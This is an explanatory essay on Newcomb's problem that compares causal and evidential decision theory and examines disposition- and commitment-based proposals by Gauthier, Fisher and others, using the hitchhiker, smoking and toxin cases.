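# Choosing dispositions and commitments in Newcomb's problem, and whether the result is a stable decision theory

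## What is Newcomb's problem, and why would anyone want to commit in advance?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of which choices are rational given what a person believes and wants. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophy in 1969. It concerns a choice involving two boxes whose contents depend on an earlier prediction of that choice. Philosophers still disagree about what to choose, because two respectable rules for choosing lead to opposite answers.

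In Newcomb's problem, people who tend to leave the guaranteed money behind usually end up much richer than people who tend to take both boxes. Perhaps, then, a rational person should ask which tendency, plan or commitment would be best to have, and then act as it requires. The philosophers David Gauthier, Edward McClennen, Justin Fisher, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn have developed proposals of this kind.

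### The boxes and the payoffs

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. She knows all of this.

| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
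|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick's agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor's forecast, as Schmidtz and Wright note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, but Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the predictor a record of 99% correct forecasts, which lets us calculate expected payoffs.

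### Two readings of expected utility

The two standard theories share one formula. An act's expected utility is the average value of the ways things might turn out, with each weighted by its probability on the supposition that the agent performs the act. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes it like this:

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w)

The sum runs over every possibility w, and u(w) is the value the agent places on w. The term cr(w : a) stands for her degree of belief in w, supposing that she does a, and the theories differ only in how they define this term.

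In that place, evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability cr(w | a), the probability of w and a together divided by the probability of a. In effect, the agent asks what she would expect if she learned that she had done a. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability of w "imaged" on a. To image on an act, she takes each way the world might be and moves its probability to the nearest possibility in which she performs the act. The nearest possibility keeps whatever the act cannot influence, including the contents of a box that the predictor filled last week.

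For EDT the 99% record goes straight into the sum, with money standing in for utility:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT favors taking one box by a wide margin. The calculation uses "99% correct" to mean the probability of a matching forecast given the choice. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with warning that it could also mean the probability of the choice given the forecast, and that the two probabilities can differ.

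For CDT the record drops out. Let p be the agent's degree of belief that the million is already in the box, whatever that may be:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff exactly $1,000 higher than one-boxing for every value of p. Other formulations of CDT, several of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out, give the same result. In David Lewis's version, for example, the agent averages over complete hypotheses about what depends causally on her act. The two that matter in Newcomb's problem are that the box is full whatever she does and that it is empty whatever she does.

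The problem does not require a nearly perfect predictor. According to Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, EDT favours one box when the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001. A predictor who is equally accurate about both choices meets that condition if their accuracy is above 50.05%.

### The dominance argument

The argument for taking both boxes doesn't depend on probabilities. Either the million is in the opaque box or it isn't. If it is, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in each column of the table, so decision theorists say it dominates one-boxing.

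*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes a retelling of the problem by the philosopher James Joyce. A rich psychologist stops you on Monday on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he paid a million dollars into your account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing otherwise. Refusing the bill now does not change your bank balance.

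Dominance reasoning can go wrong, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He mistakenly treats passing as settled when studying affects it. Both camps accept that the columns of the table must be independent of the act, but they disagree about the kind of independence. Causal theorists require only that the act not influence which column is true, while evidential theorists also require that it give no evidence about which column is true. In Newcomb's problem, the act gives a great deal of evidence about that.

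Nozick supported the causal side with a medical example, which Schmidtz and Wright retell. Joe doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them died of a heritable disease whose gene also inclines people towards academic work. Joe would like to be an academic, but becoming one would be evidence that he carries the gene. Giving up the career for that reason would be absurd, since his parentage is fixed. If Joe should ignore the correlation, a two-boxer will say, so should the agent facing the boxes. (Not every two-boxer rests the case on dominance. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject the causal dominance principle as false and defend two-boxing on other grounds.)

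### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers respond by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" They end up with millions while two-boxers end up with thousands, and everyone, including the two-boxers, could have predicted this.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave CDT its first full published statement in 1978, replied that a predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis adopts this reply but prefers to call irrationality "pre-rewarded", because the money is in place before the choice and so the choice does not cause the reward. When the two-boxers came to choose, there was no million for them to take, and taking only one box would have left them $1,000 worse off.

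Lewis did not think the reply would convert anybody. He asked whether even a one-boxer must grant that a predictor can make irrational people rich, and concluded that a one-boxer need not. Suppose the predictor announces a new policy of giving the million to those who will make whichever choice is irrational by the standards of EDT. An agent who hears this has strong reason to expect the million if she makes that choice, which makes it rational by those same standards. The story therefore contradicts itself. A one-boxer can consistently deny that anyone could knowingly face a predictor who pre-rewards irrationality, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

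That seems right, and it limits what the standard reply can establish. Meacham complains that the reply shows only that CDT is consistent, which was never in much doubt. It doesn't address the suspicion that something is wrong with a theory whose followers foresee that they will end up poor.

### Where both camps agree

So far the agent has learned of the boxes too late to influence the prediction. Suppose instead that she learns of them on Thursday, the predictor will study her on Friday, and she is due to choose on Monday. On Thursday she can also sign an irrevocable order for a lawyer to collect only the opaque box for her. An earlier act like this, which leaves no later choice to make, is called a binding act or precommitment.

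Signing on Thursday comes before the forecast and influences it, so CDT takes into account the correlation that it ignores on Monday. If the predictor is as accurate about people who have bound themselves as about anyone else, the expected value of signing under CDT is $990,000. If she doesn't sign, she knows that she will follow CDT on Monday and take both boxes, which has an expected value of $11,000. EDT gives the same two figures for the choice on Monday. A causal decision theorist should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the lawyer's services.

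Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that a follower of CDT would bind herself in advance to take one box, though he doubts that a rational agent could ever *decide* to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour one-boxing, agree that she would eagerly accept an offer to bind herself. They contrast this with a case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. There, a follower of CDT would refuse to bind herself not to smoke. Binding helps in Newcomb's problem because the predictor's forecast responds to it, but it would not remove the lesion.

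CDT thus favours arranging on Thursday to take one box, but favours taking both on Monday if she has made no arrangement. These verdicts are consistent because the two choices have different effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can hold that it is rational to cultivate a tendency to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational. On this view, someone who failed to prepare may have made a mistake, but two-boxing now does not make it worse.

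In the usual story, however, the agent has no chance to commit in advance. She learns of the predictor when the boxes are already in front of her, and in some versions the predictor acted before she could have committed to anything. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if it is rational to precommit, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Most proposals about dispositions and commitments need a similar step. The obvious objection from a defender of CDT is that the reason to sign on Thursday was to affect Friday's forecast, and an act on Monday has no such effect.

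### Two cases in which EDT fares no better

Followers of EDT can also have reason to commit in advance. Gibbard and Harper described a variant in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses. If it is, she can take both boxes for $1,001,000 or only the million-dollar box for $1,000,000. If that box is empty, she can take both for $1,000 or only the empty one for nothing. Her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes whatever she sees. The predictor foresees this, so followers of both theories usually find the million-dollar box empty, while an agent who would take only that box whatever she saw usually finds it full.

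In this variant, a contrary agent could make any prediction wrong by resolving to take only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. Meacham excludes such agents from the game. Yudkowsky and Soares have the predictor consider only what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full.

This does not refute Lewis's argument that EDT's followers can never knowingly face a predictor who rewards in advance the choices EDT advises against. His argument concerned what an agent expects when she chooses, and by then she has looked. Her regret concerns the time before she looked, when EDT advised her to commit to taking one box and, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, she would even have paid for a blindfold.

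The second case comes from Parfit (1984). A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver could take him home, and he promises her a large reward on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him. He knows that he wouldn't pay, the driver can see it too, and he spends the night in the desert. (Parfit calls this man "transparent", meaning that others can read him. It has nothing to do with transparent boxes.)

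Later writers raised the stakes and named the case Parfit's hitchhiker. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the man will die if the driver leaves him, which he counts as a loss of $1,000,000. The price of the ride is $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once he is in the city, CDT and EDT both advise him not to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares call the case precisely equivalent to the transparent boxes, and the payoffs bear them out if death counts as zero and if an agent who sees an empty box takes her $1,000:

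| | Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable forecast, agent gives up $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $999,000 |
| Favourable forecast, agent keeps $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Unfavourable forecast | $1,000 | $0 |

The columns differ by $1,000 in every row, so the difference cannot affect which choice is better. At 99% accuracy, a hitchhiker who would pay can expect $989,010, and one who would not can expect $10,000. Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the wording explains this, and that gratitude towards someone who saved your life adds a moral reason to pay that is absent from the choice of boxes. If so, people's readiness to pay is weaker evidence about rational choice than it first appears.

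### Acts, dispositions, binding acts and plans

The hitchhiker is also a convenient place to separate four things that discussions of commitment tend to run together.

Handing over $1,000 in the city is an act, and its effects all come after it, too late to get the man a ride out of the desert. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. If the man is disposed to pay his debts, he already has that disposition in the desert, where the driver can detect it, so it can get him the ride.

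The passenger could bind himself by giving the driver his bank card and code before they set off. He would then have nothing left to decide. Schwarz says that an agent who has bound herself is like an automaton, which carries out the earlier decision and makes none of its own.

If he merely decides in the desert to pay, he has a plan that he is free to drop when he reaches the city. If he keeps to it because he adopted it, he makes what philosophers call a resolute choice. Not everyone can form such a plan. Parfit's stranded man can't decide to keep his promise, even though deciding would get him home, because he knows he won't keep it and nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do.

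Meacham finds a related ambiguity in the word "binding", which can mean having extra options, such as the bank card, or having extra willpower. The difference matters because a theory can recommend using an available option without recommending willpower at the moment when keeping to the plan costs $1,000.

Anyone who proposes choosing at the higher level must say which of these things the agent chooses, when she chooses it, and by what standard she ranks the alternatives. If the standard is CDT, two questions follow. The first is whether the resulting theory is stable, meaning that someone who used it to rank ways of deciding would rank the theory itself first and see no gain in replacing it. The second is whether choosing at the higher level rescues CDT by giving its followers a causal reason to leave the $1,000 behind, even when they had no chance to commit in advance.

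## How can one choose between dispositions instead of acts?

One answer comes from moral philosophy. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) wanted to refute the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*. The Foole accepts that making a bargain can be rational, but he sees no reason to keep one when breaking it would benefit him more. Like the hitchhiker who has reached the city, he already has the benefit, and all that remains is to do his part.

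According to Parfit (2001), most writers who defend morality in self-interested terms claim that morality and self-interest coincide. Gauthier instead concedes that acting morally may be worse for us, and that we may know it, but he changes the test of rationality. The usual theory of self-interest judges each act by its expected benefit to the agent, while Gauthier applies that test only to dispositions. A disposition is rational if having it gives us the best expected results, and an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition.

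### Straightforward and constrained maximisers

The argument concerns situations like the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to cooperate. Each of them faces these payoffs, where 1 is more than c, c is more than n, and n is more than 0:

| | The other cooperates | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | c | 0 |
| She does not | 1 | n |

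Each person gets more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. But two people who both cooperate get c each, which is more than the n each they get if both refuse. So, as in Newcomb's problem, the dominance argument supports one choice and a comparison of payoffs supports the other.

In Gauthier's terms, a straightforward maximiser is disposed always to maximise his own utility. A constrained maximiser is disposed to forgo this for the sake of a fair and optimal outcome, provided he expects the others to do their part. An outcome is optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Gauthier's standard of fairness is minimax relative concession. A party's relative concession is the share he gives up of what he could have hoped to gain from the bargain, and the fair bargain is the one in which the largest such concession is as small as possible. In a symmetrical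 game like the one above, fairness and optimality together point to mutual cooperation.

A constrained maximiser is not easily exploited, because he refuses to cooperate when he expects the other person to refuse. Where nobody's choice depends on anybody else's, he behaves exactly like a straightforward maximiser.

In Gauthier's account, the agent chooses between the two dispositions by taking everybody else's disposition as fixed and working out which would be best for her. A straightforward maximiser can choose this way by her own standards. The argument thus starts from ordinary utility maximisation and tries to show that it favours adopting a different disposition.

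Gauthier's criterion, which Greene quotes, is that a disposition is rational exactly when someone who holds it "can expect his choices to yield no less utility" than he could expect from holding any other. Gauthier calls this "utility-maximization at the level of dispositions". We have to read "his choices" broadly, to include the opportunities that a disposition brings. Given what the other person did, someone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma always gets less than she would have got by refusing. But a constrained maximiser gains opportunities, because other people will enter bargains with her that they would not enter with a straightforward maximiser.

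### The case of perfectly readable people

Suppose everyone can see everyone else's disposition. In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel (2020) examines two arguments that Gauthier sets against each other, each meant to show which disposition is best for everyone in this situation.

The argument for straightforward maximisation starts with the chance, s, that the person I meet will cooperate. If I am a straightforward maximiser, I exploit her when she does, so my expected payoff is s × 1 + (1 − s) × n. If I am a constrained maximiser, I cooperate when she does, so my expected payoff is s × c + (1 − s) × n. Since 1 is more than c, straightforward maximisation has the higher expected payoff whenever s is above zero.

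Gauthier rejects this because it uses the same s for both dispositions. People who can see that I am a straightforward maximiser won't cooperate with me, so I would get n every time. If I am a constrained maximiser, other constrained maximisers will cooperate with me. If r is their share of the population, I can expect r × c + (1 − r) × n, which is more than n if r is above zero.

The argument for straightforward maximisation depends on holding s fixed, just as a two-boxer holds fixed the chance that the opaque box is full. The two-boxer has a good reason to do this on Monday, since taking the second box can't empty the opaque one. But a person's disposition does influence how others treat her if they can see it before they decide. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept Gauthier's argument for constraint without evidential reasoning.

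The argument requires people to respond to a standing disposition and not to the final act. If each player could see what the other was about to do and would match it, cooperating would bring about cooperation. A straightforward maximiser would then cooperate for his own benefit, and constraint would give him no further advantage. Constraint is advantageous only when the act comes too late to affect what the other person does, as it does for the hitchhiker in the city.

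### How readable people have to be

Nobody is perfectly readable. Gauthier therefore also considers "translucent" people, whose dispositions others can judge with better than chance accuracy but without certainty. The calculation needs three quantities:

- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a straightforward maximiser who meets a constrained one will exploit her, because she mistakes him for one of her own kind.
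- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and people meet at random.

In all other encounters both parties refuse to cooperate and get n.

A constrained maximiser meets another with probability r. She then gets c with probability p, and n otherwise. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − r, and then gets 0 with probability q, and n otherwise. Her expected utility is

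n + rp(c − n) − (1 − r)qn.

A straightforward maximiser gets n from his own kind. From a constrained maximiser, whom he meets with probability r, he gets 1 with probability q and n otherwise. His expected utility is

n + rq(1 − n).

Constraint pays when the constrained maximiser's figure is higher, that is, when rp(c − n) exceeds rq(1 − n) + (1 − r)qn. Dividing both sides by rq(c − n) gives

p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)n/[r(c − n)].

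The term (1 − n)/(c − n) is what a successful exploiter gains over non-cooperation, divided by what a cooperator gains over it. It is always greater than 1 because c is less than 1. So constrained maximisers must recognise each other more often than straightforward maximisers fool them, and how much more often depends on the temptation to exploit. The other term reflects what constrained maximisers lose to exploiters, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

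If n = 1/3 and c = 2/3, moving from non-cooperation to cooperation is worth as much as moving from cooperation to exploiting someone, and the right-hand side becomes 2 + (1 − r)/r. If half the population are constrained maximisers, p/q must then exceed 3. The table gives the threshold for other proportions of constrained maximisers, and the highest rate of exploitation they could bear if they recognised each other two-thirds of the time.

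| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must exceed | With p = 2/3, q must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 6% |
| 25% | 5 | 13% |
| 50% | 3 | 22% |
| 90% | 2.11 | 32% |

Suppose p is 2/3 and q is 1/5. If half the population is constrained, a constrained maximiser can expect 0.411 and a straightforward maximiser 0.400. If only a quarter is constrained, the figures are 0.339 and 0.367, so straightforward maximisers do better. The two dispositions do equally well when three-sevenths of the population, or about 43%, is constrained. People with the same powers of judgement should thus prefer different dispositions depending on what share of the population is constrained.

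The calculation treats r as a fact about the agent's surroundings, but if everyone is choosing a disposition by the same reasoning, r is the outcome of their choices. Whether constraint is best for each person then depends on whether most of them expect the others to be constrained. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, similarly objects that the reasoning arguably fits only a single actor who enters a population of people who simply follow rules rather than choosing rationally. That would be a serious limitation for a theory of morality among rational people. It matters less in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor follows a rule (fill the box for predicted one-boxers) and isn't choosing a disposition of its own.

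Franssen also improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation. In the formula, two constrained maximisers who fail to recognise each other both refuse and get n. But one might cooperate while the other misjudges her and refuses, in which case she gets 0 and the other gets 1. Such mistakes don't necessarily count against constraint, because with the payoffs above the pair average 1/2, compared with 1/3 if both had refused.

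Random meeting is another simplification. *Translucency, assortation, and information pooling* models one-shot public goods dilemmas, in which each member of a group does best by withholding her own contribution whatever the others do. It concludes, with support from computer simulations, that even weakly readable people can sustain cooperation if the cooperators pool what they know and exclude defectors. In the terms used above, cooperators who do this meet each other more often than r alone would imply, and they meet fewer exploiters.

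Even where the inequality holds, it shows only that constraint beats straightforward maximisation. Gauthier's criterion requires a rational disposition to do at least as well as *any* alternative. Someone could instead be disposed to cooperate with constrained maximisers but exploit people who would cooperate with him whatever he did. A constrained maximiser would treat those people fairly. If the population contains any of them, the more selective disposition does better, and by Gauthier's criterion it would be the rational one to have.

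### From bargaining partners to the predictor

MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* divides the main argument of *Morals by Agreement* into two stages. The first is that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who are similarly disposed, because this brings the highest utility one can practically get. The second is that once someone has acquired the disposition, it is rational for her to act on it. The calculations above support only the first stage, and Gauthier later gave up the move from rational disposition to rational act.

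Both stages have counterparts in Newcomb's problem, to which Gauthier applied his approach in *In the Neighborhood of the Newcomb Predictor* (1988/89). The predictor takes the place of the bargaining partner. It reads the agent's disposition imperfectly and puts $1,000,000 in the box if it finds a disposition to one-box. With a 99% accurate predictor, the one-boxing and two-boxing dispositions have expected values of $990,000 and $11,000. Because the $1,000 temptation is so small compared with the $1,000,000 prize, the one-boxing disposition is worth more even if the predictor is barely more accurate than chance, so the agent can be far less readable than a bargainer has to be. If the act then inherits its rationality from the disposition, the agent should leave the $1,000 behind on Monday.

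*Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) restates the general proposal as a rule about plans. Under this rule, an agent should do A at time t1 if, at an earlier time t0, she would maximise expected utility by following a plan that involves doing A at t1. Greene admits to taking liberties with Gauthier's version, which is about dispositions, and thinks the dispositional wording brings further problems.

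The rule doesn't specify t0, and in these cases the best plan depends on it. Greene points out that the value of an act in Newcomb's problem changes over time even though the agent's ultimate desires and her information about what the act would lead to stay the same. The hitchhiker's best plan is to pay until the driver decides whether to give him a ride, and not to pay after that. Likewise, if the predictor makes its forecast on Friday, a plan to take one box is best on Thursday and a plan to take both is best on Sunday.

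Taken literally, the rule then contradicts itself. The best plan at one earlier time involves one-boxing on Monday, and the best plan at another involves two-boxing on Monday, so the agent should do both. Someone who wants the rule to favour one-boxing could stipulate that t0 comes before the forecast. But a two-boxer would ask why the plan that was best on Thursday should determine Monday's choice when the plan that was best on Sunday should not. Replying that Thursday's plan is more profitable assumes what the two-boxer disputes.

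### Fisher's critical point

Justin Fisher offers a general way of choosing the time. In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, he argues that Gauthier's formulation has important problems and develops a version that he considers easier to defend. Its central notion is the critical point of a scenario. This is the most recent time before the choice that would have been "a natural opportunity for the normal shaping of dispositions". To find out what is rational in a given situation, one then proceeds in three steps:

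1. Locate the critical point.
2. Rank the dispositions the agent could have had from then on by their causal consequences.
3. Call rational whatever act the best of those dispositions yields in the situation.

In Newcomb's problem, Fisher places the critical point before the agent visits the predictor, when the contents of the opaque box are not yet settled. Her disposition at that point influences the prediction. The disposition to one-box causes the box to be full 99% of the time, and the disposition to two-box causes it to be empty 99% of the time. The expected values are again $990,000 and $11,000. The disposition to one-box is therefore better, and because it leads to one-boxing, one-boxing is rational.

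A causal decision theorist would sign the lawyer's order on Thursday because of these same figures. She has to actually sign it, though, while Fisher's agent needs no signature. The definition refers to a time that *would have been* a natural opportunity, so it doesn't matter that Fisher's agent had never heard of the predictor and did nothing in particular with the opportunity. The disposition she ended up with doesn't matter either. On Fisher's account, even a habitual two-boxer who learns of the boxes on Monday should take one box, like everyone else.

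Fisher's procedure also differs from EDT. When both boxes are transparent, under EDT an agent who can see the million should take both. In Fisher's procedure, the critical point still comes before the forecast. An agent disposed to leave the $1,000 only when she sees a full box can expect $990,010, and one disposed to take it whatever she sees can expect $11,000. So on Fisher's procedure she should leave the $1,000 even when she can see the million. By the same reasoning, the hitchhiker should pay.

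These verdicts depend on what counts as "natural" and "normal". Suppose the agent hears about the boxes on Saturday, after Friday's forecast, and spends the weekend thinking hard about what sort of chooser to be. People do sometimes change their dispositions through reflection. If her weekend counts as a natural opportunity, the critical point comes after the forecast, when a disposition to two-box has the better consequences. Fisher assumes that in short scenarios like Newcomb's problem the critical point comes before the first events in the standard description. This settles the standard case, but the theory leaves slightly longer cases like this one to judgement. Critics have the opposite worry about a predictor who acted before the agent was born, since any opportunity to shape her dispositions would then come after the prediction.

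Still, the critical point is an improvement on an unspecified t0 because it ties the time of evaluation to how people come to have dispositions. It also answers the two-boxer's question about Thursday and Sunday, since nothing is shaping the agent's dispositions on a typical Sunday between forecast and choice. This doesn't settle whether an evaluation made on Thursday should govern what she does on Monday.

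### The smoking case

A theory that recommends one-boxing has to be tested against cases in which an act is merely a symptom. Greene uses one by the philosopher Andy Egan, in which Susan is wondering whether to smoke. She believes that smoking is strongly correlated with lung cancer, but only because a condition tends to cause both. Among people who have the condition, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers do, and the same holds among people who don't have it. Susan would rather smoke, whether or not she is going to get cancer.

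We can compare the theories using invented numbers. Suppose that smoking is worth 1 to Susan and cancer is worth −100, and that 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers get cancer.

- EDT conditions on her act. Smoking has an expected value of 1 − 20 = −19, and abstaining has one of −2. She should abstain.
- CDT holds fixed the chance x that she will get cancer, which smoking doesn't affect. Smoking has an expected value of 1 − 100x, and abstaining has one of −100x. She should smoke.
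- Fisher's theory compares dispositions by their effects. A disposition to smoke doesn't give anybody the condition, so having the disposition is worth 1 − 100x and lacking it is worth −100x. She should smoke.

Most philosophers think that Susan should smoke, and Greene requires any satisfactory decision theory to give this answer in such cases. Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence. Susan can presumably feel her own desire to smoke, and once she has taken that into account, smoking may give her no further evidence about the condition. Greene leaves open whether a sound version of this defence exists, but Fisher's theory doesn't need one.

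The theory can treat Susan differently from the agent facing the boxes because the two cases have different causal structures. A disposition to one-box causes the forecast, and the forecast causes the million. Susan's condition causes both her inclination to smoke and her cancer, but the inclination does not cause the condition. Evaluating from an earlier time therefore changes the answer about the boxes but not the answer about smoking.

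For the smoking case to be a true Newcomb problem, a reliable prediction would have to connect the condition to the agent's future behaviour. Greene suggests a variation in which some being examines people when they are young and gives the condition to those it expects to smoke. A disposition to abstain would now protect Susan. If the critical point came before the examination, then under Fisher's theory she should not smoke, while under CDT she still should, since the examination is long past. The correlation between smoking and cancer could be exactly as strong as in the original case.

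A theory that evaluates dispositions instead of acts needs a causal base theory to recommend both one-boxing and smoking, and Fisher's proposal has one. If Susan had ranked the dispositions by how good the news of having each one would be, rather than by their effects, a disposition to abstain would have come first, because people disposed to abstain are less likely to have the condition.

### The work that "rational" does

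CDT and Fisher's theory both permit Susan to smoke, so her case gives no reason to prefer one over the other. They disagree about Newcomb's problem, where Fisher thinks arguments from intuition give no strong reason to prefer either theory. This fits the standoff Lewis described.

Fisher proposes to settle the dispute by looking at what people commonly use the notion of rationality for, which is an empirical question. He argues that we should accept his theory because it serves these uses better than CDT does.

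Greene, whose own theory also favours one-boxers, suggests that one relevant use of the concept of rationality may be to predict and explain success. If two people have equally accurate beliefs and one of them keeps ending up worse off, we often explain this by saying that she chose irrationally. CDT breaks this link between rationality and success in Newcomb's problem, because the person who is rational by its standard predictably ends up with less. Teaching is another plausible example. When we praise a child's choices as sensible or criticise them as foolish, we are partly trying to shape how she will choose in future, and for that purpose it makes sense to praise the dispositions that will serve her best.

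A causal decision theorist can dispute how much these examples prove. She can say the one-boxer is rich because the predictor detected a disposition and paid for it, without granting that the disposition was rational. She can also agree that we should teach children to be one-boxers if predictors are common, and regard this as another case where cultivating an irrational habit has good effects.

Her own example is that we use the word "rational" to give and ask for advice, often at the last moment. Someone who stands in front of the boxes on Monday and asks what it would be rational to do wants help with the options they have left, not an account of which disposition would have served them best before Friday. CDT is built to give that help. Fisher's argument therefore depends on which of these uses of "rational" matters most to the people who use the word. If it is advice at the moment of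 choice, his own test would favour CDT.

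## If a disposition is rational to have, is it rational to act on it?

Gauthier's and Fisher's theories both rely on the inference that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act as that disposition directs. A two-boxer who rejects this inference can accept that the disposition to one-box is worth more before the forecast and still take both boxes on Monday.

Many ordinary traits that are rational to have also seem rational to act on. If I have good reason to become punctual, I usually have good reason to arrive on time, because the benefits of punctuality come mostly from arriving on time. This is less clear when a disposition benefits me because of how others respond to it, while acting on it only makes me worse off. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, points out that some intentions have "autonomous effects", which don't depend on whether anyone performs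 the intended act.

### The robber and the drug

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) tests the inference on a case named after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but giving in is also dangerous, since the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his chance of getting caught. The man has a drug that will briefly make him very irrational. If he takes it, the robber will see that threats are now pointless and that the man cannot call the police. So it is rational for him to take the drug.

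Under the drug's influence, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. According to the inference, these acts are rational because they come from a state it was rational to enter. Gauthier accepted this, and added that the acts help to convince the robber, so they should count as rational on any theory. Parfit then altered the case. The robber now watches the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the crazy acts do only harm. On Gauthier's view they are still rational, provided the harm is smaller than the benefit of being in the drugged state.

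Parfit finds this very hard to believe, and it seems to refute the inference as a general principle. Its bearing on one-boxing is less clear. The robber leaves because no threat will make the man open the safe, not because the man will burn his manuscripts. The predictor, however, fills the box because it expects the very act that the one-boxer later performs. Gauthier could restrict his inference to acts of the kind that other people respond to in advance. The restricted version would cover leaving $1,000 behind but not burning manuscripts. To test it, we need a case where someone is rewarded for being disposed to do a particular act, but the act is pointless by the time they are due to do it.

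### The toxin puzzle

Kavka supplied such a case in 1983. In the version in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994), a wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes that you then sincerely intend to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day and do no lasting harm. The scholar is so good at discerning intentions that you have little hope of fooling him. Whether you actually drink the toxin has no effect on the money.

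You would gladly accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But you know tonight that by morning you will either have the money or not, and that drinking the toxin will then bring you only the illness. Kavka had already argued, in his work on deterrence, that nobody can rationally intend an act just because the intention would be useful. A person can rationally intend an act only if her disposition to do it arises in the right way from her view of the reasons for doing it. She can pledge to drink, but that is only *trying* to form the intention. If this is correct, a rational person will find it hard to earn the million.

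The puzzle resembles Newcomb's problem in offering a large reward for a disposition and imposing a small loss for acting on it. But the scholar reads a present state of mind, whereas the predictor forecasts an act. Someone who sincerely intends at midnight to drink but changes her mind the next morning keeps the million, and the scholar has made no mistake. If the predictor fills the opaque box for someone who plans to take only that box but then takes both, its prediction was wrong.

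The puzzle arises even if the scholar is fallible. Wapner (2024) notes that Kavka assumes perfect accuracy, and reports estimates that current lie detection correctly identifies between 70% and 80% of both true and false statements. If the detector were right 75% of the time for both, a sincere person would receive $750,000 on average and a liar $250,000. Being sincere would therefore still be worth an extra $500,000 in advance, even though drinking the toxin in the morning would still achieve nothing.

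### When a threat has failed

An earlier example of Kavka's has far higher stakes than a day's illness. A nation can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might end the human race. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He is writing about morality, but the same puzzle arises about rationality whenever carrying out a failed threat would ruin the person who made it.

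Gauthier once defended carrying out such threats, arguing that anyone who accepts a policy of deterrence cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, replied that one can consistently accept the policy and reject the retaliation, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate actions, each to be judged on its own merits. Parfit adds that the policy doesn't really require retaliation. The intention deters, and retaliating if deterrence fails is an unwelcome side effect.

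Lewis also considers a subtler argument on Gauthier's side. To give yourself an intention, you have to create something in yourself that would motivate you to act, and that something would be a desire. Acting on the intention then satisfies the desire, so the act seems rational after all. Lewis answers that if the new desire doesn't fit rationally with your other desires, the act is rational only in a minimal sense. For example, someone might prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a dislike of transparent boxes. Leaving the $1,000 would satisfy that dislike, but her other desires would give her no reason to leave it.

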